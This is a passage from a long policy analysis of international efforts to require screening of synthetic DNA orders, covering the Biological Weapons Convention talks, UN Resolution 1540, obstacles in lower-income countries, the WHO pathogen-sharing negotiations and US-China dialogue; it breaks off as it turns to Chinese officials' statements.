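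The next conference, in 2027, could treat DNA orders similarly. It might agree that Article IV requires governments to make providers check sequences and customers, and that each government will describe its rules to the others. This agreement would have some legal weight, because what the parties to a treaty later agree it means counts towards its interpretation. Wording that only encouraged governments to consider screening would have much less.

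Even the stronger version would leave each country to set the length threshold, the list of sequences and the penalties. It would give ministries that want to act a common starting point. It would also give diplomats a reason to ask the other ministries what they have done, but no one would gain the power to check the answers.

Enforcement is weak throughout the convention. A government that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did both in 2022, over American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. When it asked the Council for an investigation, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

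### How the inspection protocol ended

The parties once came close to agreeing on inspections. In 1994 they set up an Ad Hoc Group, which spent more than six years negotiating a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages.

Under the draft, governments would have declared their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories, high-containment laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Inspectors from a new international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random to encourage accurate declarations, and could have returned to clear up questions. A government could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious facility or an alleged attack.

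On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government couldn't support the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would do little to deter it, and that visits could expose biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. American officials also worried that the draft would weaken export controls.

Supporters replied that the draft let the host limit what inspectors saw, and that chemical companies already operated under inspections required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. They thought a government would find it harder to hide a weapons programme if it had to declare its main facilities and answer questions about them, though they didn't expect visits to prove a country innocent. Some also pointed out that the United States had itself pressed for the weaker inspections it was now criticising.

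The American objections were more consistent than critics allowed, because an inspector could miss a hidden weapons laboratory and still learn valuable secrets at an honest vaccine company. But the objections applied to one particular balance between access and secrecy, and by refusing to negotiate further, the United States ruled out finding a better one.

Because the talks required consensus, the American refusal then ended them. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for non-governmental groups since 2006, recalls in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that a number of delegates wanted to go on without the United States but could not. The Ad Hoc Group's mandate still formally exists, and member states have been careful to leave it intact in later decisions.

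The protocol dealt with states' weapons programmes, so its inspectors would not have checked whether a company screened its DNA orders. Its failure still matters for screening because it left the convention without an organisation that could write guidance, compare national laws or send experts. The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty has about 500 staff. The BWC had a four-person support unit and a budget of $2.1 million in 2023, according to an article from MP-IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute. According to the same article, routine biological inspections are technically possible, but how much governments would pay for them is an open question.

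### The second attempt

For two decades the parties met to exchange views but negotiated very little. The American position had softened somewhat by 2021, when President Biden's national security adviser called for an end to "all-or-nothing mindsets" and promised practical proposals (Sullivan, 2021, *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach*).

In December 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". Its seven topics are cooperation, science, transparency, verification, national implementation, help after an attack, and the convention's institutions and money. The conference gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025. The group must adopt its report by consensus, and the report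 only makes recommendations. The next review conference must then agree on what to do with them, so a single government can block any proposal at either stage.

The conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, one of which would advise the parties on science. In the negotiators' design, a review group would report to governments every year, and temporary groups of experts could study particular subjects. The experts would act as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. DNA synthesis would be an obvious subject for them, and advice from a body with members from every region might persuade governments that distrust American or industry standards.

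The other mechanism would match countries that need help with countries willing to give it. It is meant to fulfil the convention's promise of sharing technology for peaceful purposes. A steering group would oversee it, and a trust fund would pay for projects. These projects could include helping a government write and enforce a screening law, if it asked for help.

The October 2025 draft contains very little about screening. Its section on national implementation encourages governments to update their laws on "dual-use materials, technologies, science, and disease surveillance", but does not mention DNA synthesis. The Arms Control Association had urged the parties to use these talks to consider safeguards for benchtop synthesisers. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026)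 also calls for the measures to cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible.

The draft would also have the 2027 conference begin a review of the forms for the parties' annual declarations, a less conspicuous step that may prove more useful. The parties are supposed to exchange these declarations, known as confidence-building measures, about their laboratories, outbreaks and laws. The form covers laws on weapons, exports, imports, biosafety and biosecurity, but has no separate question on DNA orders. Adding a question on screening would produce the first official list of which governments require it, though it would not oblige anyone to screen. The list would have gaps, since only a little over half of the parties have filed declarations in recent years.

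### Who blocked what in 2025 and 2026?

The group missed its target. When its December 2025 session ended, negotiators had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft. Guthrie blames much of the delay on Iran, which repeatedly reopened points where no other delegation had supported it.

The annual meeting of all the parties began the following Monday and closed the same day, although it was due to last three days. The Trench, an arms-control blog, writes that Russia blocked the agenda. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records instead that delegates adopted the agenda but could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure. Since the 2022 conference, Russia has objected to how observers take part in these meetings. Without rules of procedure, the parties have been unable to properly discuss the convention's finances or its support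 unit's work, and have done little each year except set the dates of the next meetings.

| Session of the working group | Text agreed by the end | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About half, formally | Iran reopened old debates, especially on the cooperation mechanism |
| February 2026 | 75%, formally or informally | The role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and verification |
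| August 2026 | 93.5%, formally or informally | Export refusals, outside donors, and whether verification should be legally binding |
| 7–11 December 2026 | Not yet held | Whatever remains |

Progress in February was slow. On the fourth day Russia suggested that the group was only giving the text a "first reading", three years after the talks began. The chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected this, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

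August also began badly, when several delegations refused to confirm in the full meeting what they had accepted in private. According to Guthrie's daily reports, collected in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Iran and Russia were the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. Ministers from the two countries had met a week earlier and agreed to cooperate more closely, mentioning the BWC by name.

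There were other obstacles too. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the section on verification. It opposed letting the trust fund accept money from donors that aren't parties to the convention, such as the EU, though every other delegation that spoke was in favour. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that China promotes. China had already accepted weaker wording on the guidelines and would make no further concessions.

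The hardest dispute is over refused exports. Some importing countries want a way to challenge another government's decision not to sell them equipment or materials, but exporting countries insist that the decision is theirs alone. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes the question as still deeply contested after the session. A buyer's government could use a right of challenge to contest an Australia Group member's refusal to license a synthesis machine.

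The 93.5% figure may overstate how close the group is to success. It measures the share of words agreed, and the unsettled text includes who will make decisions in the new bodies and whether those decisions will need consensus. Under the usual diplomatic practice, agreement on each paragraph also depends on agreement on the whole report, so if the report fails, no government has to stand by any of it.

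The final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, so its result isn't yet known. The parties then meet from 14 to 16 December to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately, because anything it only starts might have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032. The proposed group on verification would report to the Eleventh and itself work by consensus.

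Failure could do more harm to the convention than just missing a deadline. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that governments would pay for another four years of talks, and has heard individual delegates wonder about using the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons and could be a basis for investigating attacks, but it would be a poor substitute on screening because it has no equivalent of Article IV.

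### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump unexpectedly raised the subject of verification, which the United States had avoided since 2001. He told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

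The White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper on the idea to the working group that December. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes in detail the one event that followed, a lunchtime presentation in Geneva on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and didn't connect it with AI. No public design for the system appears to have followed in 2026.

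AI could do some of this work. The Georgetown Security Studies Review describes software that would read declarations in many languages, compare them with public and commercial data, and flag omissions worth asking about. This could help the support unit, which has a staff of four. But the main difficulty with verification is that the same equipment and procedures can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, as Fluegel explains. Software that finds an undeclared fermenter still can't determine what the owner intends to do with it. Governments would also have to trust whoever built the system and chose its data, and according to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped questions about that.

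Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts most of the technical criticism but thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening. They could offer Washington a chance to export American AI tools, for example to help poorer countries with their declarations, in return for its support for the convention. That hope was reasonable in December 2025, but it depended on the president's continued interest, and the American objections of August 2026 suggest that the speech did not make his negotiators much more flexible.

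In his talk, DiNanno linked DNA screening to Article IV, which requires states to prevent the acquisition of biological weapons. The Trench treats the link as a stretch, but that duty is a natural basis for checking who buys DNA that could be used to make such weapons. If the United States keeps to this reading, it could propose the same language for the 2027 declaration. That language would help screening more than an AI system that nobody has designed.

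### What the Security Council already requires

The Security Council can bind all UN members without their individual consent. It did so in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution also applies to states that are not parties to the BWC, including Israel, Egypt and Syria.

Governments must outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make or acquire these weapons. They must also have "appropriate effective" measures to account for, secure and physically protect related materials, and to control their borders and exports. "Related materials" includes equipment and technology covered by international treaties and arrangements or included on national control lists. Since the Australia Group lists the larger DNA synthesisers, there is a good case that the resolution already requires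 export controls on them.

The resolution suits DNA screening better than the convention does in one respect, because it concerns the kind of buyer that screening is meant to stop. A government could reasonably cite it as the reason for a screening law, but another could just as reasonably reply that a criminal ban and locked laboratories are "appropriate" for a country with no DNA company.

Each government must report to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members on what it has done. More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have filed at least one report, far more than submit the BWC's annual declarations. But many governments have rarely updated their reports, and a report can count as filed even if it lists hardly any biological controls. Neither the number of reports nor the number of declarations shows how many countries have controls that work, and neither system counts how many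 require DNA screening.

The committee compares national laws with a standard checklist and helps arrange assistance. It doesn't inspect anything, investigate violations or impose penalties. It decides by consensus, so any of its 15 members can hold up its work. Adding DNA screening to the checklist would be a modest improvement and would not require a new resolution. The committee must carry out a full review before December 2027, around the time of the BWC's conference.

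A resolution that explicitly required screening would be much stronger. It would need nine votes in the Council and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France. That reduces the number of governments able to block it alone from nearly 190 to five, but the five include Russia and the United States. Many countries would also resent having 15 governments write a law for them, as some did in 2004, and governments that had no part in writing a requirement may comply with it only on paper.

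### Is consensus worth its price?

Consensus gives BWC decisions an authority that other routes lack. The main DNA-producing countries are all parties to the convention. If all parties agreed that Article IV requires screening, no government could dismiss the duty as a Western trade barrier or a small club's project. The consensus rule also protects countries that a larger bloc would otherwise always outvote. At the February session, some delegates argued strongly that multilateral cooperation depends on consensus, while others complained that it gives each state a veto, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

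The record since 2001 supports the complaint. One government ended the protocol talks, another has kept the annual meetings from discussing substantive issues, and two or three have slowed a report that most of the others would accept. These governments faced few consequences. A country that blocks a decision keeps all its rights under the treaty, and the others cannot go ahead within the treaty without its agreement.

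Some sceptics would give up on negotiation altogether. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to create biological weapons as "disconnected from reality". Such an agreement would be far more ambitious than a shared understanding on DNA orders, under which governments would regulate a commercial service without limiting anyone's AI. Still, the working group has taken almost four years to get most of the way through a text that hardly mentions the subject.

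The consensus rule does less harm if the parties agree only on a general duty and leave the details to others. A declaration adopted in 2027 would normally stand until 2032. A requirement that governments have DNA orders screened could last that long, but length thresholds and sequence lists need revising more often.

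## Why do many lower-income countries have no screening rules?

If the 2027 conference agreed that the convention requires DNA screening, most governments would be writing their first screening rule. Rich countries are only slightly ahead. No country legally required screening in 2024, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and Britain still relies on voluntary guidance. But governments in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America have neither guidance nor a draft law.

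The most direct evidence comes from in-depth interviews that IBBIS conducted in 15 African countries. Researchers there described little or no screening by the providers they used, which IBBIS attributed largely to the lack of clear regulations. Zakaria and colleagues, who include staff of IBBIS and SecureDNA, conclude that the absence of rules usually reflects a lack of policy frameworks rather than opposition. They write that screening is absent from political debate in many regions.

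The interviews support that conclusion only in part. Zakaria and colleagues don't report how many researchers took part or how IBBIS chose them. Researchers notice if a provider asks who they are, but not if its software compares their sequence with a database, so the interviews are better evidence about customer checks than about sequence screening. Researchers also can't speak for their governments, and a ministry may not have objected to screening rules only because nobody has asked it to adopt any.

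Mui (2024), of Johns Hopkins, reports that sessions with stakeholders in Kenya, the Philippines, Indonesia and India found no national policy or guidance on the misuse of gene synthesis. The Asia Centre for Health Security, which is mapping the region's rules, says oversight seems less comprehensive in many Asian countries. In South America, scarce funding and a small biotechnology industry have held back synthetic biology, which may have given governments less reason to think about DNA orders.

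Lack of money may be only part of the explanation. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) argues that states have little interest in regulating these technologies because biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield. That reason would apply to rich and poor governments alike.

Among lower-income countries, the lack of a screening rule matters most in India, which has the third-largest number of custom synthesis companies in the world. That ranking comes from *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU*, a Manifund fundraising page on which IBBIS describes its work with providers.

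### Practical obstacles

Specialists are scarce. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026), a review of African laws and strategies, describes national authorities with few inspectors and few people who understand both molecular biology and AI. Responsibility is also split. An environment ministry may handle biosafety, a defence ministry biosecurity and a communications ministry AI, so no ministry is clearly responsible for DNA orders.

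Existing laws don't fill the gap, because most of them are about genetically modified organisms. Many governments wrote them to carry out the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on moving such organisms across borders. Ethiopia's law, for example, covers the import, transit, contained use and release of modified organisms. Synthetic DNA is not an organism, so it can enter a country without triggering these rules. Nigeria went further in 2019, when an amendment gave its biosafety agency authority over synthetic biology and gene editing, so the country may need trained staff and a procedure more than a new law.

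The difficulty for small providers is cost. Free software has removed one expense, but someone still has to check customers and investigate matches. At the prices IFP cites, a company with 500 customers would spend about $7,000 on human checks, or $590 with help from AI. Lower wages would reduce the cost of human checks in many countries, but the work may take longer there because legitimate customers often lack the institutional email addresses that make a check easy.

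A company that pays for screening gets little in return if its government has no screening policy. Zakaria and colleagues point out that such a company receives no official recognition and has no clear place to report a suspicious order.

African laboratories also buy much of their DNA abroad, so a rule for domestic companies would miss those orders. Masisi and colleagues find that in many African regions no common rule requires anyone to verify that the supplier screened imported DNA, so screening depends on the foreign company's own policy. This weakens IBBIS's explanation a little, since a German company can screen a Kenyan order even if Kenya has no screening law.

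A government could put the duty on buyers instead, as the United States has done with its grant recipients. That is riskier for a country that depends on imports and has few alternative suppliers, because a laboratory might have nowhere else to buy if the rule cut off its usual supplier. *Strengthening Biomedical Research and Healthcare in Africa Through Localized Reagent Production* reports that Egypt, for example, imports $131 million of reagents, the chemicals that laboratories use in tests and experiments, and exports $1.51 million.

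Health ministries have more urgent problems too. After Ebola and COVID-19, African governments and foreign donors invested in diagnostics, genetic sequencing and safer laboratories. The 2026–2030 biosecurity plan of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, concentrates on physical containment and has no certified training in sequence screening, according to Masisi and colleagues. These priorities are defensible. Better diagnostics will help in the next outbreak, whereas screening helps only if it prevents a rare event, and most of the benefit would go to other countries.

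Controls on computing seem even less likely. Nigeria's AI strategy, for instance, calls for more local computing power. Masisi and colleagues cite a study in which only about 10% of researchers in most African countries had access to high-performance computers. A government trying to get more chips has little reason to restrict access to them.

Finally, a ministry or company that wants to start screening has too many models to choose from. The American policy, the European proposal, the British guidance, the industry protocol and the ISO standard all differ, and the United States replaced its own framework after two and a half years. Zakaria and colleagues worry about "policy leapfrogging", in which guidance moves on to AI-designed sequences before many providers have begun basic checks. Newcomers may then decide that the checks they could manage aren't worth doing. *Why implementation gaps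 could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* warns that even in the United States, sequence rules may overburden poorly resourced institutions and appear more thorough than they are.

### Controls and the promise of technology

None of these obstacles involves opposition to DNA screening, but many developing countries oppose other controls on the supply of biological goods and could come to see screening as another such control.

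Their main legal argument is Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, which commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Members must also avoid hampering one another's economic or technological development when they apply the convention. Many developing countries see this as a bargain in which they renounced the weapons in return for the technology. When a member of the Australia Group, which they never joined, refuses to export a fermenter or a synthesis machine, they see a broken promise. The exporters answer that Article III forbids them to supply a weapons programme, so they have to check before they sell.

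Both sides' positions have a basis in the treaty, but it has no procedure for deciding between them. The dispute over refused exports was therefore still holding up the BWC talks in August 2026.

DNA screening is easier to defend than an export refusal because it examines each order, and the great majority are harmless. But it burdens some scientists more than others. A provider in Europe can verify a scientist at a famous university in minutes, but it may delay or refuse an order from the Kenyan researcher in the earlier example if she works at a small institute with no website. There appear to be no public figures on how often this happens, so it is hard to say how serious the grievance is.

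A national rule could improve her access. If Kenya kept a register of its laboratories and named an office to vouch for them, a foreign provider could check with that office. A sceptical government might find this argument more persuasive than a warning about bioterrorism.

### The dispute over pathogen samples

The World Health Organization's members are having a similar argument about viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. A 2011 agreement settled the dispute for pandemic influenza by linking access to samples with contributions from manufacturers, but it doesn't cover other diseases.

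The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is supposed to extend the idea. Under its Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS) system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential in return for access to the vaccines, tests and medicines that others develop from them. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. The assembly left the working details to an annex, and governments can't sign the agreement until the assembly adopts that annex.

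Developing countries want a guarantee that if they share a virus, they will receive the resulting products. This would require WHO to know who uses the data, and users to accept enforceable obligations. Developed countries want anonymous access to the sequences, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, which shares developing countries' view that this would make benefit-sharing unworkable. The argument for open access is speed. In January 2020, companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of the genome's publication, without first having to register or sign a contract.

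Rich countries want to know who buys synthesis machines, and poorer countries object to the checks. The positions are reversed for pathogen sequences, where poorer countries want to identify the users. Each side favours controls on what it supplies and easy access to what it needs. Registering users also interests biosecurity specialists, because it would leave a record of who had downloaded the sequence of a dangerous virus.

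News.at reports that nine rounds of talks between July 2025 and November 2026 produced no agreement. The hard questions depend on one another. A government doesn't want to commit to sharing samples before it knows what it will receive, and a manufacturer can't estimate the cost of its obligations before it knows what triggers them. In July 2026 delegates were discussing contracts, the laboratory network and the definition of benefits. In November they were still discussing how to distribute the benefits in a legally binding system and what the laboratories would do. The whole agreement has to wait for the annex, so both sides also have something valuable to withhold.

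The French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, nevertheless called the November round remarkably constructive. Negotiators missed their original target, the assembly of May 2026, and are now due to finish by the assembly of May 2027. They plan further rounds in January, February and March. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so an agreed text wouldn't bind it.

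The talks offer two lessons for DNA screening. Poorer countries asked to take on a security duty with nothing in return would probably make the same complaint they already make about export controls. But negotiating one legally binding agreement that covers both the duty and the reward could take years.

### Adopting screening in steps

Zakaria and colleagues propose treating screening as a range of practices. A country could start with the easier ones, with help, and improve over time. The proposal has 11 components, which fall into roughly seven steps.

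| Step | What it involves | Signs of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence screening | Comparing orders with a recognised, current dataset, using cheap or subsidised tools | Share of domestic providers that screen at all |
| Simple customer checks | Confirming email, affiliation and delivery address, and looking for obvious warning signs | Written procedures, trained staff, records of orders declined or delayed |
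| Records and reporting | Keeping logs, naming a responsible person, setting a route for suspicious orders | Share of providers with a named contact |
| Common standards | Using the ISO standard, the industry protocol and a shared list of sequences that call for customer checks | National guidance and company policies that refer to them |
| Advanced checks | Considering what a sequence does, allowing for AI designs, verifying risky orders more closely | Fewer unexplained high-risk orders from customers nobody can verify |
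| Testing and sharing information | Joining proficiency tests and reporting attempts to get around screening | Detection that improves over time |
| Enforcement | Linking screening to export controls, public purchasing and funding, then legal duties | Proportionate penalties, with small providers still in the market |

Governments and companies would first run joint pilot projects to find out what a minimal system looks like in a particular country. Enforcement would come late, so that small companies don't leave the regulated market before anyone has helped them comply.

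The order makes sense, except that testing should start at the first step. Most of the early indicators measure paperwork, and a company can have written procedures, a named contact and screening software and still ship dangerous DNA, as nearly all the consortium members in the 1918 influenza test did. Testing this early seems feasible, because providers can already take a basic blinded test of their software.

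Zakaria and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the whole framework. It doesn't deal systematically with benchtop synthesisers, and because it sets no deadlines, a country could stay on the first step indefinitely.

Critics can reply that under a partial check, a buyer who knows which companies don't screen can still order from them. Against other buyers, the value of a partial check depends on whether it delays a better measure. Suppose that no provider in a country screens, so every dangerous order passes. If half the providers then adopt a basic check that catches 60% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a provider at random succeeds 70% of the time.

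Suppose instead that the government does nothing for five years and then introduces a full system that stops 90% of dangerous orders. Over ten years, an average of 55% of dangerous orders would pass. If the country takes the basic step now and still introduces the full system in year five, the average falls to 40%. If it takes the basic step and never goes further, the average is 70%, which is worse than waiting. On these numbers, the first step is worthwhile unless it delays the full system by more than two and a half years. Most countries without rules have no full system on the way, so there is little to delay. But the risk of delay is why the missing dates are a weakness.

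Publicising which providers screen creates another problem, because the deterrence that IFP hopes for depends on buyers not knowing this. Zakaria and colleagues want funders and public purchasers to recognise providers that take part, which means identifying them. Buyers could then use a list of these providers to guess which others might not screen. Governments could reduce this risk by publishing only national totals, but then a small company would lose the commercial reward for joining.

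### What has anyone offered in return?

The main help offered so far is free software. IBBIS gives away the Common Mechanism, a screening tool, and helps companies install it. Its late 2026 update on Manifund is the best available evidence of whether this works. The number of users rose by 25% in a quarter, a high rate partly because there were few users to begin with. A new user in Latin America now screens every order automatically, and a large African provider plans to adopt the tool. A large Chinese company finished testing it within six weeks.

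These figures are IBBIS's own, from a fundraising page, and most are percentages. The smallest whole numbers that fit them are 28 organisations considering, testing or using the software at the start of the quarter and 34 at the end. The organisations are in 16 countries, none of them low-income by the World Bank's definition and only one, India, lower-middle-income. This spread is reasonable if the aim is to reach the companies that make the most DNA, but the programme has hardly reached the countries with the least capacity.

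Companies also need persuading to adopt free screening software. They take a median of seven months from first contact to adoption, and IBBIS finds that meeting them in person makes a large difference. It says that fewer than ten people in the world work full-time on persuading providers to screen. IBBIS asked for up to $265,000 to hire one person for a year and pay for travel, meetings and marketing. This is a tiny sum compared with RAND's estimate of what a single large pandemic would cost the EU, though nobody has shown how many dangerous orders it would stop.

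Training is at an earlier stage. The Brown Pandemic Center's *Biosecurity Game Changers Fellowship* is placing fellows with partner organisations, including Africa CDC and IBBIS, in 2026–27. A fellowship can produce some of the specialists that ministries lack, but it is too soon to know whether fellows will stay in government or write any rules. Kato and colleagues, who work for a synthetic biology network based in Kampala, want shared screening infrastructure as well as training, because lower-resource countries may lack capacity even when their politicians are willing. The BWC's proposed trust fund could pay for both, but it doesn't exist yet.

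All this help has gone to companies and individuals, and no lower-income government appears to have adopted a screening rule because of it. A regional model law may be a better way to reach governments. African countries already have a common legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity. Masisi and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the first four countries to bring it into national law: Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone. If that framework included a screening clause, each ministry would not have to draft its own, though every government would still need someone to enforce it.

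## Can the United States and China adopt matching safeguards?

A model law would help African governments, but few African countries have DNA companies for it to cover. The United States and China together have more than half of the companies that make gene-length DNA, according to IFP, and neither country requires all of its companies to screen orders. If both did, buyers looking for a lax supplier would have far fewer to choose from.

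ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34%, and Hopkins puts the American share of purchases at 30–40%, though both figures should be read with some care.

The 34% figure is close to IFP's count, which places 33% of gene-length DNA makers in China, but it looks too high for the wider industry. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) uses the IBBIS map, which lists 111 companies making custom DNA or RNA in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India. The paper puts India's share at about 9%, which implies roughly 340 companies worldwide, with about 22% in China and 32% in the United States. China seems to lead in long DNA, while the United States leads when companies that make only short pieces are included.

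The American figure comes from a commercial report on the market for oligonucleotides, which are short pieces of DNA or RNA. Hopkins says the share depends on which market segments are included and is higher for short pieces, so it may be lower for the gene-length orders that most worry biosecurity specialists.

The first percentage counts companies and the second measures purchases, so they can't be compared directly. But they show that the Chinese government has authority over many of the sellers, while the US government can set conditions for many of the buyers.

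### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. A fourth meeting is due at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The specific agreements on AI date from September.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held trade talks in New York with Vice-Premier He Lifeng. The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI and gives no details (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

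At the Washington summit a few days later, the two governments set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. China's foreign ministry also announced the channel and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

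American officials set limits straight away. Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". His view also matters for DNA screening, because his office was responsible for replacing the old American framework. He would presumably object to a joint regulator, but not to separate national rules that matched.

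In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned "new areas of risk management" but did not name any.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, 2026). China also promised in its statement an action plan for the relationship and closer cooperation on AI and drug control, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain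 chip row*.

In press reports of their statements, neither government mentions biosecurity or DNA screening, but the agenda leaves room for biology. AI developers commonly test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, so experts comparing testing methods would probably discuss that risk. An "incident" might also include an attempt to obtain a pathogen with an AI model's help. Still, talks about models could go on for years without covering what DNA companies check.

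### The case for starting with DNA orders

ChinaTalk argues that screening belongs on the dialogue's agenda because neither country has a strong reason to oppose it. The cost falls mainly on DNA companies, so neither country has to slow its AI developers. Screening would barely slow biotechnology either, since a DNA order takes days and a new drug takes years. A pandemic that started in either country would also hurt the other.

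China may have an additional reason to check DNA orders. According to ChinaTalk, China's best AI models perform about as well as Western ones on tests of biological skills that could be misused, but have much weaker safeguards. Many are also open, so users can remove whatever safeguards they have. Beijing wants its companies to keep publishing models, and checking DNA orders would reduce the danger without stopping them. I think this is the most persuasive part of the argument because it doesn't depend on goodwill towards Washington.

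ChinaTalk also expects customer checks to be easier in China, where the authorities already verify the identity of most of the population. This advantage is limited because an identity card doesn't show whether a customer has a legitimate use for a sequence, and Chinese companies also sell to foreigners whom the authorities have never registered.

Some large companies with operations in China already screen voluntarily. GenScript helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, BGI joined in 2017, and Tsingke is also a member. No Indian company belongs to it, according to Namdeo and Ameneiros. If China mandated screening, several big companies would already have procedures in place, although the 1918 influenza test showed that membership doesn't guarantee good screening.

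### Cooperation with and without trust

The argument that screening needs little trust depends on ChinaTalk's distinction between contingent and demonstrated cooperation. In contingent cooperation, each side acts only because the other does. A country that destroys its missiles while its rival secretly keeps its own ends up weaker, so it will want inspections before it starts. In demonstrated cooperation, each side takes a step it wants to take anyway and provides evidence that it has done so. Neither side needs to trust the other at the beginning, though trust can grow as the steps accumulate.

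DNA screening is largely a safeguard that a country can benefit from on its own. RAND's European study found that a mandate would pay for itself even if other countries did nothing. If China adopted one and Congress didn't, China would still stop some dangerous orders. If China announced a mandate but failed to enforce it, Americans would be no less safe than they are now.

The arrangement can work without inspections only while the United States keeps its own checks. If Washington began accepting Chinese certificates in place of American screening, a false certificate could let a dangerous order through, so inspections would become necessary. The two countries can therefore adopt similar rules with little trust, but mutual recognition would require much more.

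Drug control offers a useful precedent. In May 2019 China placed all fentanyl-related substances under control as a class, which the United States had long requested. In August 2022 China suspended talks on drug enforcement to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The 2019 controls stayed in force because they were Chinese law. But traffickers had by then moved to the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and controlling those required the contact that China had just cut off. Screening rules could have the same weakness, because their lists and software need updating.

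Parallel steps also don't guarantee matching rules. Beijing might choose a different length threshold or list of sequences, and a law it wrote for its own reasons might regulate sales to Chinese customers more closely than exports. Sharing evidence is also difficult because test results are sensitive. The two governments could exchange only the pass rates from blinded test orders, but each would still have to trust the other's numbers.

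### What Chinese officials and experts have said

The Chinese government appears to have made no public statement for or against mandatory DNA screening. Its most closely related official positions concern scientists' conduct and the risks of AI.

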